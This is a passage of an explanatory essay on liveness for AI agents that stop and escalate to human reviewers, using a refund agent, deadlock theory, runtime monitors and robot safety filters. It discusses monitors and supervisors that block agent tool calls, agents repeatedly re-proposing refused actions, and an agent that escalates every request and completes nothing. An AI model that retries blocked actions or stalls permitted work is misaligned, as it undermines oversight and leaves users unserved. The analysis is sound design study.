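# Liveness guarantees for AI systems that are allowed to stop and escalate

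## What does it mean for an agent that may stop to be live?

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that pursues a task by taking actions such as sending messages, editing files, or moving money. Some of these actions do irreversible damage, so developers give many agents a stopping rule, a condition under which the agent must halt instead of carrying out an action. The agent then passes the decision to a person, the reviewer, in a step called escalation. Requests waiting for an answer make up the review queue.

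A stopping rule protects against bad actions, but it doesn't guarantee that anything happens after the stop. The reviewer may be on holiday, the same request may be sent back repeatedly for the same correction, or newer requests may keep overtaking it. Computer scientists have studied such failures since the 1970s in programs whose parts run side by side and wait for one another. They use "liveness" for the guarantee that something good eventually happens and "safety" for the guarantee that something bad never does.

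### The refund agent

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typically short escalation rule: the agent escalates if its chance of success falls below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds an autonomous spending limit. For example, suppose an agent that handles refund requests for an online shop uses only the spending limit. It pays refunds of up to 100 dollars itself and must stop and ask a reviewer about larger ones. Each case is always in one of six states.

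| State | Meaning | What can come next |
|---|---|---|
| working | the agent is handling the case itself | closed (small refund paid), waiting |
| waiting | the request is in the review queue and the agent may not pay | waiting, approved, refused, expired |
| approved | the reviewer has agreed | closed, once the agent has paid |
| refused | the reviewer has declined | closed |
| expired | the permitted waiting time has run out | closed, with a stated fallback |
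| closed | the record holds an outcome: done, refused or expired | closed |

An agent in the waiting state can stay there because a reviewer has not answered yet, and this causes most of the trouble. It can move to expired only if the shop has set a limit on waiting. We assume for now that it has not.

A run is one complete history of the system, written as an infinite sequence of states. If the system finishes, the last state repeats forever. A small refund gives the run working, closed, closed, and so on. A large one might give working, waiting, waiting, approved, closed, closed, and so on. If approval never comes, the run is working, waiting, waiting, without end.

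### Safety and liveness

*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) introduced the terms safety and liveness to the theory of programs. A safety property is a statement that something will not happen, such as a program stopping with a wrong answer. A liveness property is a statement that something must happen, such as the program stopping at all.

In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) turned these descriptions into exact definitions. They treat a property as a set of runs, and a program has the property if all its runs are in the set.

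- P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning that already settles the matter: however the run goes on from there, it stays outside P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning, whatever it contains, has some continuation that puts the whole run in P.

"The agent never pays more than 100 dollars without approval" is a safety property. If the agent breaks it, an auditor can point to the payment, and nothing that happens later repairs the breach. "The case eventually closes" is a liveness property. After forty days of silence, the reviewer may still answer on day forty-one, so an auditor can't prove a violation from any finite log. A bounded response, such as an answer within two days, is also a safety property, because an auditor can identify exactly when the agent missed the deadline.

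Many requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties, such as "the case closes, and no large refund leaves the account before a reviewer approves it". Alpern and Schneider used topology to prove that every such property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. A more elementary argument uses a construction that also appears in Lamport's *A Science of Concurrent Programs* (2025).

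Let P be any property, and let S contain every run whose finite beginnings can all be continued to runs in P. S is a safety property, and it includes P. Let L contain every run in P and every run outside S. A run in both S and L must be in P, so P is the intersection of S and L. L is a liveness property because every finite beginning has a continuation in L. If some continuation is in P, that continuation is also in L. If none is, then every continuation is outside S and therefore in L.

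For the refund requirement, S is the payment rule and L is "the case closes, or the agent has already broken the payment rule". When S holds, L is equivalent to "the case closes".

The split matters in practice because the two halves need different proofs. A safety proof needs an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every step preserves, while a liveness proof needs a quantity that falls with every step and cannot fall forever. For the refund agent, we can try assigning 3 to working, 2 to waiting, 1 to each of the three decided states, and 0 to closed. Every move towards closed in the table lowers the number, except the step from waiting to waiting, which leaves it at 2. The proof fails only at that step, and repairing it requires an assumption about the reviewer or the clock.

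Safety and liveness requirements can also clash when people write them separately. Lamport (2019), in *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness*, calls a pair of them machine closed if every finite sequence that respects the safety property can be extended to a run that satisfies both. This condition is easy to violate. Fettke and Reisig (2026), in *Trust by design*, model the refund department of a retail company, where human staff decide the claims. Only designated staff may decide claims about a given article, nobody may decide their own claim, and every claim must eventually be accepted or rejected. If an employee returns an article for which no one else has authority, the claim breaks no rule when it arrives, but nobody can ever decide it without breaking one.

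### An agent that always stops

Suppose a cautious developer changes the refund agent so that it escalates every request, and nobody reads the queue. The agent never overpays, pays the wrong customer or leaks data. It satisfies every rule of the form "never do X", where X is an action, but it finishes no requests. Lamport warns in the 2025 book that "a program that does nothing satisfies most safety properties". The word "most" is needed because Alpern and Schneider also count freedom from deadlock as a safety property, and an idle program can fail it.

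Recent proofs about language-model agents show how easily a guarantee can omit liveness. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proves, under eight assumptions, that no protected action takes the modelled agent outside its original task or into a forbidden state. A companion theorem on success proves only that the final state is correct if the agent's graph of goals closes. The paper explicitly does not claim that the agent terminates or finds a plan that closes.

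*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) includes the reviewer in its proof and calls this reviewer the counselor. After the agent escalates, all activity stops until the counselor decides, so the decision is guaranteed to fit the current state of the system. The theorems cover invariants, log integrity and data types. These properties still hold if the counselor never decides, because nothing changes while the system is stopped.

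The value of guaranteeing that something happens "eventually" is open to question, because a reviewer who takes a thousand years to answer still satisfies the guarantee. Lamport conceded in 1977 that real programs need an answer within a reasonable time. The 2025 book defends the guarantee on the grounds that proving a program eventually ends is easier than proving it ends by a given date, and a program that never ends will not end soon enough. Working out why a program must end also requires finding out what has to happen first. For an agent that escalates, this is probably the largest benefit, because it identifies every person and outside service the agent depends on.

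### Always, eventually, and merely possibly

Temporal logic is a notation for requirements of this kind. In a single run, its operator G ("always") means that a statement holds now and at every later moment, and F ("eventually") means that it holds now or at some later moment. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) uses both for an agent that has to cross a field of cells, some with bombs. G(not bomb) is the safety requirement and F(goal) is the liveness requirement. An agent that starts on a harmless cell and never moves meets the safety requirement but not the liveness requirement.

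From a given state, though, a system usually has many possible futures, or paths. When the refund agent is in the waiting state, for example, the reviewer may agree, decline or stay silent. Two more operators describe these paths. A means "on all paths" and E means "on some path", so AF means that something eventually happens on every path, and EF means that it eventually happens on at least one.

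The central requirement for an agent that may stop is then

**AG(waiting → AF closed)**

where the arrow means "implies". In words: on every path and at every moment, if a case is waiting, then it will eventually be closed, whatever happens from there. Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025), in *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, use the same pattern. They list thirty requirements for systems in which a host agent splits a user's request into sub-tasks and hands these to other agents and tools. The first on the list is that every request eventually gets a response, AG(request → AF response). These are specifications against which an engineer can test a system, by hand or with a program that searches a model of it.

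A weaker formula looks confusingly similar:

**AG EF closed**

AG EF closed means that from every state the system can reach, some path leads to closed, though the system may never take it. The refund agent without a time limit satisfies this property, because the reviewer could still answer at any point while the agent waits. It fails AG(waiting → AF closed), because on one possible path the reviewer never answers.

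Dropping the AG weakens the requirement again. Allegrini and colleagues describe one of their requirements as "it is always possible" to reach a state in which the host agent replies, and write it as EF(response). That formula requires only one path from the starting state to a reply, so a system can satisfy it and still be able to reach a state from which no reply is possible. The formula that matches their description is AG EF(response).

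Statements about what is possible also differ in kind from safety and liveness, because they are not properties of a single run. Watching one case stay open forever does not refute AG EF closed, since a different continuation might have closed it. In his 2025 book, Lamport sees almost no practical use in knowing that a system might do something without any idea of how probable it is. He does find possibility useful for checking the model itself. If users should always be able to enter a request, and the model contains a state from which they never can, then the model is wrong. For a customer with an open claim, Lamport's skepticism seems right, since "someone could still approve this" is true of every forgotten request.

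### Deadlock, livelock, starvation and fairness

The requirement AG(waiting → AF closed) can fail in several ways.

*Deadlock* is a state in which each party waits for another and none can move. The reviewer wants to see a receipt before deciding and has asked for it in a comment on the request. The agent is not allowed to act on the case until the reviewer has decided, so it never fetches the receipt, and the case is stuck even though both are following their instructions.

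In a *livelock*, a system keeps acting indefinitely without making progress. Suppose the shop lets the agent revise a refused request and file it again. The reviewer refuses because the amount lacks a justification, the agent rewrites the text without adding one, and the case keeps cycling through waiting, refused and working. An alarm that checks for idle agents will miss this, because the agent is never idle for long.

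*Starvation* occurs when one request waits forever while the reviewer serves others. For example, a reviewer who always takes the quickest request first will never reach a complicated 4,000-dollar claim if easy ones keep arriving, even though the daily count of decisions may look excellent.

*Fairness* is the assumption that nothing that stays possible is put off forever, and it excludes such runs. *Progress, Justness and Fairness* (van Glabbeek and Höfner, 2018) classifies a dozen versions of it and distinguishes two strengths. Weak fairness requires a step to occur eventually if, from some moment on, it remains possible without interruption. Strong fairness requires this even if the step only becomes possible again and again. If a reviewer could answer at any hour, weak fairness is enough to guarantee an eventual answer. If the approval page works only in office hours, an answer is possible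 every working day but never continuously, so only strong fairness rules out endless waiting.

In a finite model, AG EF closed implies the central requirement if we assume strong fairness towards every move. A run that goes on forever must visit some state infinitely often. Because the run is fair, it takes each possible move out of that state, then each possible move out of the states that follow, so it eventually reaches closed if any path leads there. AG EF closed alone establishes only that reaching closed is always possible, and the guarantee that a run does reach it depends on the fairness assumption.

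Van Glabbeek and Höfner call liveness proved by assuming fairness a conditional guarantee, and say that when the system does not behave fairly, "all bets are off". They add that ordinary implementations tend not to be fair, and that assuming fairness carelessly can make a verification yield false results. *Justness* (2019) repeats the view that such assumptions are unwarranted by default. In one of its examples, a customer named Bart is sure of getting a beer only if one assumes fairness.

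A weaker assumption, called progress, is that a system that can make a move will eventually make one. Nearly everyone assumes this, often without mentioning it, and the usual temporal logics have it built in. *Ensuring Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems* (2019) uses the example of a croissant. If the system may remain in its initial state forever, nobody can prove that the croissant will get eaten. Progress is a reasonable enough assumption for the agent's own steps, since after an approval only a crash keeps the software from paying.

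The reviewer's answer, however, is not one of the agent's own steps. The same paper cautions that the plain progress assumption rules out too many behaviours for systems that interact with their surroundings. Fettke and Reisig's model of a refund department is an example. They combine small results about six modules to prove that every claim ends in acceptance or rejection. For the deciding module, they show that a claim with an assigned employee leads to a decision, but they justify this only by the rule for how steps occur in this type of model. The model therefore excludes an employee who could decide but never does. The step that assigns the employee also requires somebody to be idle.

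The same thing can happen to the refund agent if someone accidentally leaves "waiting" out of the table's list of states that can follow waiting. AG(waiting → AF closed) then becomes true, even though the reviewers are as slow as before.

### Recorded outcomes and completed tasks

Even when the central requirement truly holds, it guarantees only that every escalated case reaches a recorded outcome, which may be done, refused, or expired with a stated fallback. It does not guarantee task completion, which means that the requested work gets done. Allegrini and colleagues distinguish the two in their notation. They require that each sub-task, once created, eventually ends as completed, as an error or as canceled. A system in which every sub-task ends as an error fully meets this requirement.

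A refund agent could do the same. If it could wait no more than one minute before falling back to closing the case without payment, every large claim would get an outcome almost at once, but customers would hardly consider that a service.

Completion needs its own formula. AG(approved → AF paid) requires the agent to eventually pay every claim a reviewer has approved. This is more sensible than AG(waiting → AF paid), which would oblige the shop to pay every large claim, including the fraudulent ones that the reviewer is there to refuse. Neither formula covers whether the amount is right, which is a safety question of the same type as the conditional success theorem in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, where the result is correct if the agent reaches one.

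The two promises also depend on different people. A developer can guarantee a recorded outcome because the agent, while it is still running, can write "expired" into a record without anyone's help, but a person must approve a refund of 150 dollars.

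## Why can blocking unsafe actions leave an agent with nothing it may do?

Developers usually apply a stopping rule with a monitor, a program that sits between the agent and its tools, checks each action just before it happens, and blocks those that break a rule. Computer scientists call this runtime enforcement. A monitor can classify every action correctly and still let the agent reach a point where every remaining action is forbidden. The agent is then stuck even if every reviewer answers promptly.

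### What a monitor can enforce by ending a run

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works out what a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and terminate the program before a forbidden one. Firewalls and most operating system protections work this way. In one example, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read" and "file read", and in the second it terminates the program at the first attempt to send.

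Monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties. A monitor observes one run, so whether a run satisfies the policy must depend on that run alone. The run might also end at any moment, so the monitor can't allow a violation that a later step might repair. If the monitor rejects a run, it must do so after a finite number of steps. Any policy that meets these conditions is a safety property in Alpern and Schneider's sense.

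A monitor can therefore enforce "no large refund without approval" on the refund agent, but it can't enforce "the case eventually closes", because terminating the agent would never help close the case. Schneider gives a similar example from online trade, a policy that forbids a provider to do anything after a customer pays except deliver the service. A provider that takes the money and then stops altogether has obeyed this policy. The stronger policy, that payment guarantees service, is not a safety property.

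Adding a deadline doesn't solve the problem. "The customer gets an answer within two days" is a safety property, but Schneider points out that a monitor can't enforce it, because time keeps passing after the program is terminated. If the limit counts the program's own steps instead of seconds, a monitor can enforce it by halting the program just before the limit, which satisfies the rule but leaves the customer without an answer.

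*Soteria* (2026) tests language-model agents on a benchmark called Toolathlon, in which one rule requires an agent that has written a file to read it back. An existing guard, NeMo, can block a write that lacks a preceding read, but it can't make the agent read the file back later. The best agent without a guard finished 30.2% of the tasks, but only 11.6% without breaking a rule. With NeMo or one of two other guards, the success rate was between 0 and 9.3%, so blocking bad calls evidently did not turn the offending runs into successful ones. *Soteria*'s own method, which checks a whole plan before the agent starts, reached 9.3 to 18.6% without violations.

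Blocking can also help an agent finish. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) studies agents that silently corrupt a database by making a change that the shop's or airline's policy forbids, after which the task can no longer succeed. Small Python checks run just before each change raised the success rate in that setting. Whether blocking helps probably depends on what the agent can do after a refusal. If there is another way to reach the goal, blocking the mistake lets the agent still use it.

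### Monitors that hold actions back

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, gave the monitor more options. An edit automaton can suppress an action the program attempts, or insert one the program did not attempt. It can also delay an action by suppressing it and inserting it later. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), the same researchers asked what such monitors can enforce on programs that may run forever.

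They require that the monitor's output always obey the policy and that the monitor leave unchanged any run that already obeys it. Without the second requirement, a monitor could enforce almost any policy by discarding the program's actions and producing some harmless run of its own.

The method resembles a database transaction. The monitor signals to the program that its actions have succeeded but holds them back, releasing them all when the sequence so far satisfies the policy. This works for what Ligatti and colleagues call infinite renewal properties, in which an infinite run is valid exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are valid.

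Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties. One example is the policy that a program that does anything must eventually write an audit entry. Once the program writes the entry, every longer beginning of the run is valid. If it never does, only the empty beginning is valid.

"Every case that opens eventually closes" is also a liveness property, but it is not a renewal property if several cases can be open at once. Ligatti and colleagues show this with resources that a program acquires and releases. Similarly, the refund agent might open case 1, open case 2, close case 1, open case 3, close case 2, open case 4, and so on. Every case closes, but after the first step at least one is always open. A busy shop always has open cases, so a monitor that waits for all of them to close before releasing anything will wait forever.

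Even when an edit automaton can enforce a liveness property, it may do so by blocking everything the program does. If the program never writes its audit entry, the monitor never releases any of its actions. The resulting empty run counts as valid because Ligatti and colleagues have to assume that doing nothing satisfies the policy. The monitor could try to insert the missing entry itself, but it can't detect whether the program was about to write one. If the program was, inserting the entry changes a valid run.

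Many of an AI agent's actions are also impossible to hold back. The 2005 paper gives the example of an email that the program needs a reply to. The monitor can't pretend to have sent the email, wait for an answer, and then decide whether to send it. A monitor also can't insert an action that requires a secret key it doesn't have. It presumably can't insert a reviewer's approval either, since the reviewer wouldn't have reviewed anything.

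### Supervisors that look ahead

*The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989) surveys an approach from control theory in which an engineer models the whole system and computes in advance which events to disable in each state. The program that disables them is called the supervisor. Some events, such as a machine breaking down, are uncontrollable, meaning the supervisor cannot disable them. The engineer also marks the states that represent a finished task. The supervised system is nonblocking if every state it can reach has some path to a marked state.

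The following five-state model of a large refund shows how the computation works. The supervisor can disable only the agent's two moves, promising and scheduling, and cannot control the reviewer or the bank.

| State | Possible moves |
|---|---|
| open (start) | the reviewer decides → closed; the agent promises the customer payment tonight → promised |
| promised | the agent schedules the transfer for midnight → scheduled |
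| scheduled | the reviewer decides and the agent acts on it in time → closed; the bank pays at midnight → unapproved |
| unapproved | none (the shop has paid a large refund that nobody approved) |
| closed | none (the finished state) |

1. Remove *unapproved*, the bad state.
2. *Scheduled* has a path to closed, but the bank may pay before the reviewer decides, and the supervisor can't prevent this. Remove *scheduled* as well.
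3. The only move from *promised* led to *scheduled*. It can no longer reach closed, so remove it.
4. *Open* still has a path to closed through the reviewer. Nothing else changes, and the computation ends.

The resulting supervisor's only rule is that the agent may not promise payment on an open claim. A monitor that blocks only the last dangerous step would allow the promise, which harms nobody by itself, and then block the scheduling. This would leave the agent in the promised state with no permitted move, although neither the agent nor the monitor had broken a rule.

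Ramadge and Wonham prove that a least restrictive solution always exists, so the pruning forbids only what it must. If the pruning removes the starting state, no safe nonblocking supervisor exists and the engineer has to change the system. The computation is fast relative to the number of states, but that number can grow exponentially with the number of components. Feng, Cai and Wonham (2009), in *A structural approach to the nonblocking supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, therefore look for smaller models that preserve the nonblocking property.

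In another example from the 1989 survey, a cat and a mouse live in a maze of five rooms with one-way doors. They must never be in the same room, and both must always be able to return to their starting rooms. There are 25 combinations of positions, but the supervisor needs only two states. If the cat leaves its starting room, the supervisor shuts the mouse in. If the mouse leaves, the supervisor shuts the cat in and lets the mouse enter only rooms from which it can get back.

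Nonblocking is the property AG EF closed from the refund agent's first model. It guarantees only that a claim can always still reach *closed*, so a claim can stay in *open* forever if the reviewer never decides. This kind of supervisor can disable events but can't force them.

In the classical theory, a disabled event doesn't occur. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a language-model agent receives the refusal as an error message and may propose the same action again. An agent could repeat this indefinitely even though a permitted path to the goal exists. The paper therefore counts how many refusals or model calls a supervisor causes, and looks for the safe nonblocking supervisors that hinder the agent least.

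*MENTOR* (2026) makes refusals more useful. It works out in advance which tool calls are unsafe and which bring the task closer to completion. When it blocks a call, it returns either a call the agent must make first or corrected arguments. It also blocks the agent from declaring an incomplete task done. In one variant, it makes the forbidden calls impossible to generate and the useful ones more likely. This addresses the agent's tendency to repeat itself, as long as a useful call exists.

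Combining supervisors is riskier than combining monitors. If two of Schneider's monitors watch the same program, the program has to satisfy both policies. But Ramadge and Wonham warn that two nonblocking supervisors can block when they act together. Suppose the fraud team's supervisor allows a reviewer to approve a refund only after a fraud check, and the finance team's supervisor allows a fraud check, which costs money, only after a reviewer has approved the refund. The agent has a way to finish under either rule alone, but not under both. A company that adds guards from different teams or vendors may not notice such a conflict until the first large claim arrives.

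### Somewhere safe to stop

Halting can cause harm, unlike in the cases so far. Suppose an agent has to move 5,000 dollars between accounts at two banks by withdrawing the money from one and then depositing it in the other. After the withdrawal, the agent notices that the name on the second account doesn't match, and its stopping rule applies. The money is now in neither account. If the owner's rent is due the next morning, the halt causes the harm, even though every action the agent took was permitted. A robotaxi that stops in the middle of an intersection has the same problem.

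The simplest repair is to check the name before the withdrawal. When later checks are unavoidable, the developer can give each step a compensating step that undoes it, such as returning the money to the first account. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, a 2026 survey, reports that one such system, SagaLLM, associates the actions in a workflow with agents that carry out the compensation. The stopping rule must allow these compensating steps. If the agent needs approval for any payment above 100 dollars, returning the 5,000 dollars also needs approval, and the agent is stuck again. Some actions, such as sending an email, have no real compensation.

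Engineers who control vehicles and chemical plants face this problem constantly, because their systems keep changing while the computer calculates. In model predictive control, the computer plans several steps ahead, carries out the first, then plans again from the new state. There may be a permitted plan at one step but none at the next, for example if a car has driven too fast towards the edge of its sensors' range. A controller is *recursively feasible* if a permitted plan at one step guarantees one at the next.

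Designers usually obtain this guarantee by requiring every plan to end in a safe state, where a simple known controller can keep the system indefinitely. For a car, this might be standing still at the side of the road. A next plan then always exists, because the computer can drop the step it has just carried out from the old plan and add one step of the simple controller at the end. This assumes that the model predicts the car's movements correctly. A car that never leaves its parking space also satisfies recursive feasibility, so recursive feasibility alone doesn't guarantee that the car reaches its destination.

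The Simplex architecture uses a similar idea for software that nobody can fully verify. A sophisticated controller does the work, and a second one, simple enough for engineers to prove safe, can take over. Lui Sha described the architecture in the 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", according to Crenshaw's dissertation (2008).

The difficult part is deciding when to switch. *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, by Yang, Islam and colleagues, bases the decision on the recoverable region, the set of states from which the simple controller is guaranteed to bring the system back to safety. The system has to switch before it leaves this region. For the money transfer, the simple controller could be a short script that returns the withdrawn amount, and the system would leave the recoverable region when the second bank pays the money out to a stranger.

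The proof behind Simplex depends on an accurate model of the system. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how the system behaves, so that the original backup no longer works. An agent's backup script has a similar weakness if it depends on the bank connection whose failure caused the halt.

### Robots that freeze

Robotics offers clear evidence that safety checks can bring a machine to a standstill. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the "freezing robot" problem in crowds. Once the surroundings are complex enough, the robot's planning software classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes pointless evasive movements.

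A robot in a crowd can freeze if it can't predict people well enough, because it assumes that each person could go almost anywhere and the regions it has to avoid grow until they fill the room. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, shows that the robot can also freeze when it knows each person's path exactly. If people approach shoulder to shoulder, their predicted paths leave no gap. In reality they would step aside, but the planner doesn't account for this because it treats their movements as independent of the robot's. The resulting behaviour isn't always safe either. In one cafeteria run, the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

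The proposed remedy is to predict the paths of the robot and the people together. The planner starts with a separate prediction for each of them and lowers the probability of any combination of paths in which two of them come too close. It then picks the most probable combination and moves the robot along the robot's path in it. In this joint prediction, the people and the robot make room for each other.

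Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, with 488 runs over about three months in which a robot had to cross six metres of lunchtime crowd in a university cafeteria. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best cooperative one. A simpler planner that only reacted to nearby obstacles failed at densities above 0.55 people per square metre. The best cooperative planner did about as well as a human steering the robot by remote control, even at densities near one person per square metre. An operator walked within a few metres of the robot in every run. This probably influenced the crowd, though the researchers tried to keep it the same for all planners.

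The cooperative robot keeps moving because it assumes that people will make way. The researchers concede that their model of human behaviour is presumably incorrect. The assumption that people will make way resembles the fairness assumption about a reviewer, except that a mistake here can cause a collision. *Frozone* relies less on cooperation. It predicts where pedestrians will go, marks the zone where the robot could freeze or get in their way, and steers the robot around that zone early.

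Crowds are not necessary for freezing. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, proved that it can happen with one robot, one round obstacle and perfect information. They studied a common type of safety filter, which at every instant computes the smallest steering command *u* that satisfies two conditions:

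- A function *h* measures how far the robot is from the obstacle and is zero at its edge. The command must satisfy d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The robot may approach the obstacle only ever more slowly, and at the edge it may not approach at all.
- A function *V* measures how far the robot is from its goal. The command should satisfy d*V*/d*t* ≤ −γ(*V*) + *w*, where γ(*V*) is the desired rate of progress and *w* is the shortfall. The filter keeps *w* small but doesn't have to make it zero.

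The first condition is the safety requirement, and the second pushes the robot towards the goal. The safety requirement is strict, but the second condition can be relaxed so that the computation always has a solution.

In their simulation, the goal is at (0, 0), and the obstacle is a circle of radius 1.5 centred at (0, 3). The measure of distance is *V* = ½(6*x*₁² + *x*₂²), which weights sideways distance more heavily than vertical distance. A robot at the top of the obstacle, at (0, 4.5), can lower *V* immediately only by moving down, but the obstacle is in the way. If it slides around the edge, *V* rises from about 10.1 to about 12.2 before it starts to fall. The smallest permitted command is therefore zero, and the robot stays where it is.

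Control theorists call such a point an equilibrium. This one is also asymptotically stable, which means that a robot that starts close enough to it, or is pushed slightly away from it, ends up there. Reis and colleagues found that even a robot starting far from the obstacle could get stuck. *V* is the quantity that is supposed to keep falling in the liveness proofs described earlier. It keeps falling when there is no obstacle, but the filter can block every step that would lower it.

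Reis and Aguiar (2024), in *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework*, equate liveness with the requirement that the system settle at its goal, and describe the unwanted rest points as a cause of deadlocks. They also prove that the filter always has a permitted command if the robot starts in a safe position, the goal is safe, and the robot stays still when it receives no command. This holds because such a robot may always stand still, which is also how it fails to reach its goal.

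### Getting past the rest points

If *V* weighted both directions equally, *V* would decrease on either side of the obstacle's top. The robot could still balance there, but the slightest push would send it around the obstacle. Because this behavior depends on the shape of *V*, Reis and colleagues modify the filter to rotate *V* around the goal whenever the robot comes close to the obstacle, so that the direction of progress never points straight into it. They prove that no rest points remain on the edge of a convex obstacle, provided the robot can steer in every direction. Every simulated run reached the goal.

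*On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) extends the analysis by locating every possible rest point for a broad class of systems, and proposes another modified filter. The 2024 paper by Reis and Aguiar covers several obstacles and derives conditions under which a given *V* creates no stable rest point away from the goal. If *V* doesn't meet these conditions, the controller gradually changes the shape of *V*.

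Some remedies give up part of the safety guarantee. Reis and Aguiar describe an earlier method that resolves deadlocks by slightly disturbing the safety conditions. This frees the robot in some cases, but if the robot is stuck at the edge of the safe region, the disturbance can push it outside. The equivalent for the refund agent would be to raise the spending limit whenever the queue stops moving.

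*Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems and Affine Control Barrier Functions* (2026) considers the simplest case, a linear system with one straight boundary. It gives conditions under which the safety filter creates new rest points, lets the system's state grow without bound, or leaves the system certain to reach the goal from any safe starting position.

*Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) explains that if the robot's original controller is linear and the obstacle is round, the filtered system must have at least one rest point besides the goal. The best possible result is a single unstable one. The paper's method trains the controller together with its filter. Before training, the robot got stuck from a range of starting positions around the obstacle. After training, it reached the goal from every position tested, and the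 remaining rest point appeared to be unstable.

*Safe Stabilising Full-Order Affine Control Barrier Functions for Linear Systems (Extended)* (2026) instead changes the original controller so that the filter remains in place but never has to intervene. For linear systems with a straight boundary, it constructs a controller that is safe by itself and always brings the system to its goal. This requires a mathematical model of the controller and the system, which engineers have for linear machines but not for language models.

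## How do waiting agents get stuck, and how can this be detected?

An agent can get stuck even when its own rules always leave it a way to finish, because the person or program it depends on is waiting too. Operating system designers met this problem when they let several programs share disks and files. *System Deadlocks* (Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani, 1971) surveys their early work and lists four conditions that must all hold for a deadlock to occur.

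### One locked record

Suppose agent A is about to pay a 400-dollar refund. It locks the customer's record so that nobody can change it in the meantime, then asks the reviewer for approval. The reviewer won't approve the refund without a fraud report from agent B. Agent B needs the record to write the report, but A has locked it, so none of the three can continue.

| Condition | In this case | A remedy that removes it |
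|---|---|---|
| Mutual exclusion: only one party at a time can use a thing | only A can open the record | B reads a copy of the record |
| Hold and wait: parties keep what they have while they wait for more | A keeps the record while it waits for approval | A requests the record and the approval together, and gets neither until both are available |
| No preemption: nobody can take a thing from its holder | nobody can unlock the record except A | A has to give up the record if approval doesn't come at once, and request it again later |
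| Circular wait: the parties wait for one another in a circle | A waits for the reviewer, the reviewer for B, and B for A | everyone follows a fixed order: approval, report, record |

Removing any one condition is enough to prevent deadlock, but each remedy has a drawback. A copy can be out of date, and Coffman and colleagues point out that programs can't safely share a file while one of them is changing it. Requesting everything at once can leave resources reserved but unused for long periods. Giving up the record is practical only if A can easily save its work and resume it.

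Under a fixed order, anyone who holds or owes a thing may wait only for things that come later in the order. Every chain of waits then moves forward through the order, so it can't return to its start. If the order is approval, report, record, the reviewer may owe an approval while waiting for a report, and B may owe a report while waiting for a record. A breaks the rule by holding a record while waiting for an approval. The easiest remedy for the refund agent is probably to escalate first, lock the record once it has the approval, and then check that nothing relevant has changed.

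### The wait-for graph

A wait-for graph has a dot for each party and an arrow from each party to whoever it is waiting for. If A is waiting for the reviewer, the reviewer for B, and B for A, the arrows form a cycle. When each party needs everything it is waiting for, and there is only one of each thing, there is a deadlock if and only if the graph has a cycle.

A program that has the whole graph can easily detect a deadlock. *SyncPlan* (2026), a system for coordinating language-model agents, checks that the arrows don't already lead from agent *j* to agent *i* before it adds an arrow from *i* to *j*. In the refund case, the first two arrows would pass, but the arrow from B to A would fail because A already leads to B through the reviewer. However, *SyncPlan* draws an arrow only when one agent waits for another, and handles waiting for an object separately. To catch the refund deadlock, a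 developer would have to add the reviewer to the graph and translate "B waits for the record" into "B waits for A".

After finding a cycle, the system has to break it, for example by aborting one of the parties, taking a resource from it, or letting its wait time out. Coffman and colleagues describe a search for the set of resources that can be taken away with the least disruption. In the refund case, the obvious choice is A's lock, since A hasn't paid anything yet.

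### Searching without an overview

Agent A might run on the shop's servers, while the reviewer works in a ticketing tool and agent B belongs to an outside vendor. No single program then has a record of all three arrows. *Distributed Deadlock Detection* (Chandy, Misra and Haas, 1983) solves this problem with short messages called probes. A probe (*i*, *j*, *k*) is part of a search started for *i*, and is sent from *j* to *k* because *j* is waiting for *k*.

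1. A has been waiting for some time, so its system sends the probe (A, A, reviewer).
2. The ticketing tool checks that the reviewer is waiting for something, has not yet answered A, and has not already received a probe from this search. It then notes that A depends on the reviewer and sends (A, reviewer, B).
3. B's system makes the same checks and sends (A, B, A).
4. A's system receives a probe from A's own search. A is therefore waiting for itself, and the system reports a deadlock.

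If one of the parties is working instead of waiting, its system discards the probe and the search ends without an alarm. A party that needs several things forwards the probe to everyone it is waiting for. Each search needs at most one probe for each pair of parties that communicate.

Chandy and colleagues prove that a search started by a party in a cycle always finds the deadlock, and that the algorithm never reports a false one. They also warn that detection may fail if the information about who is waiting for whom is wrong. This is a serious limitation with human reviewers. If a reviewer writes "let me see the fraud report first" in a comment, the ticketing tool won't record that the reviewer is waiting, so it would discard the probe as if the reviewer were busy deciding.

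### False alarms from old information

A simpler idea is to have one program ask every system for its arrows and put the graph together. The trouble is that the answers come from different moments. Florida State University's *Lecture #9* gives this as the reason why Obermarck's algorithm, which passes pieces of the graph between computers, reports deadlocks that don't exist. It could happen to the shop like this:

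- **10:00** The collecting program reads A's system: A is waiting for the reviewer.
- **10:01** The reviewer approves, and A starts to pay while still holding the record.
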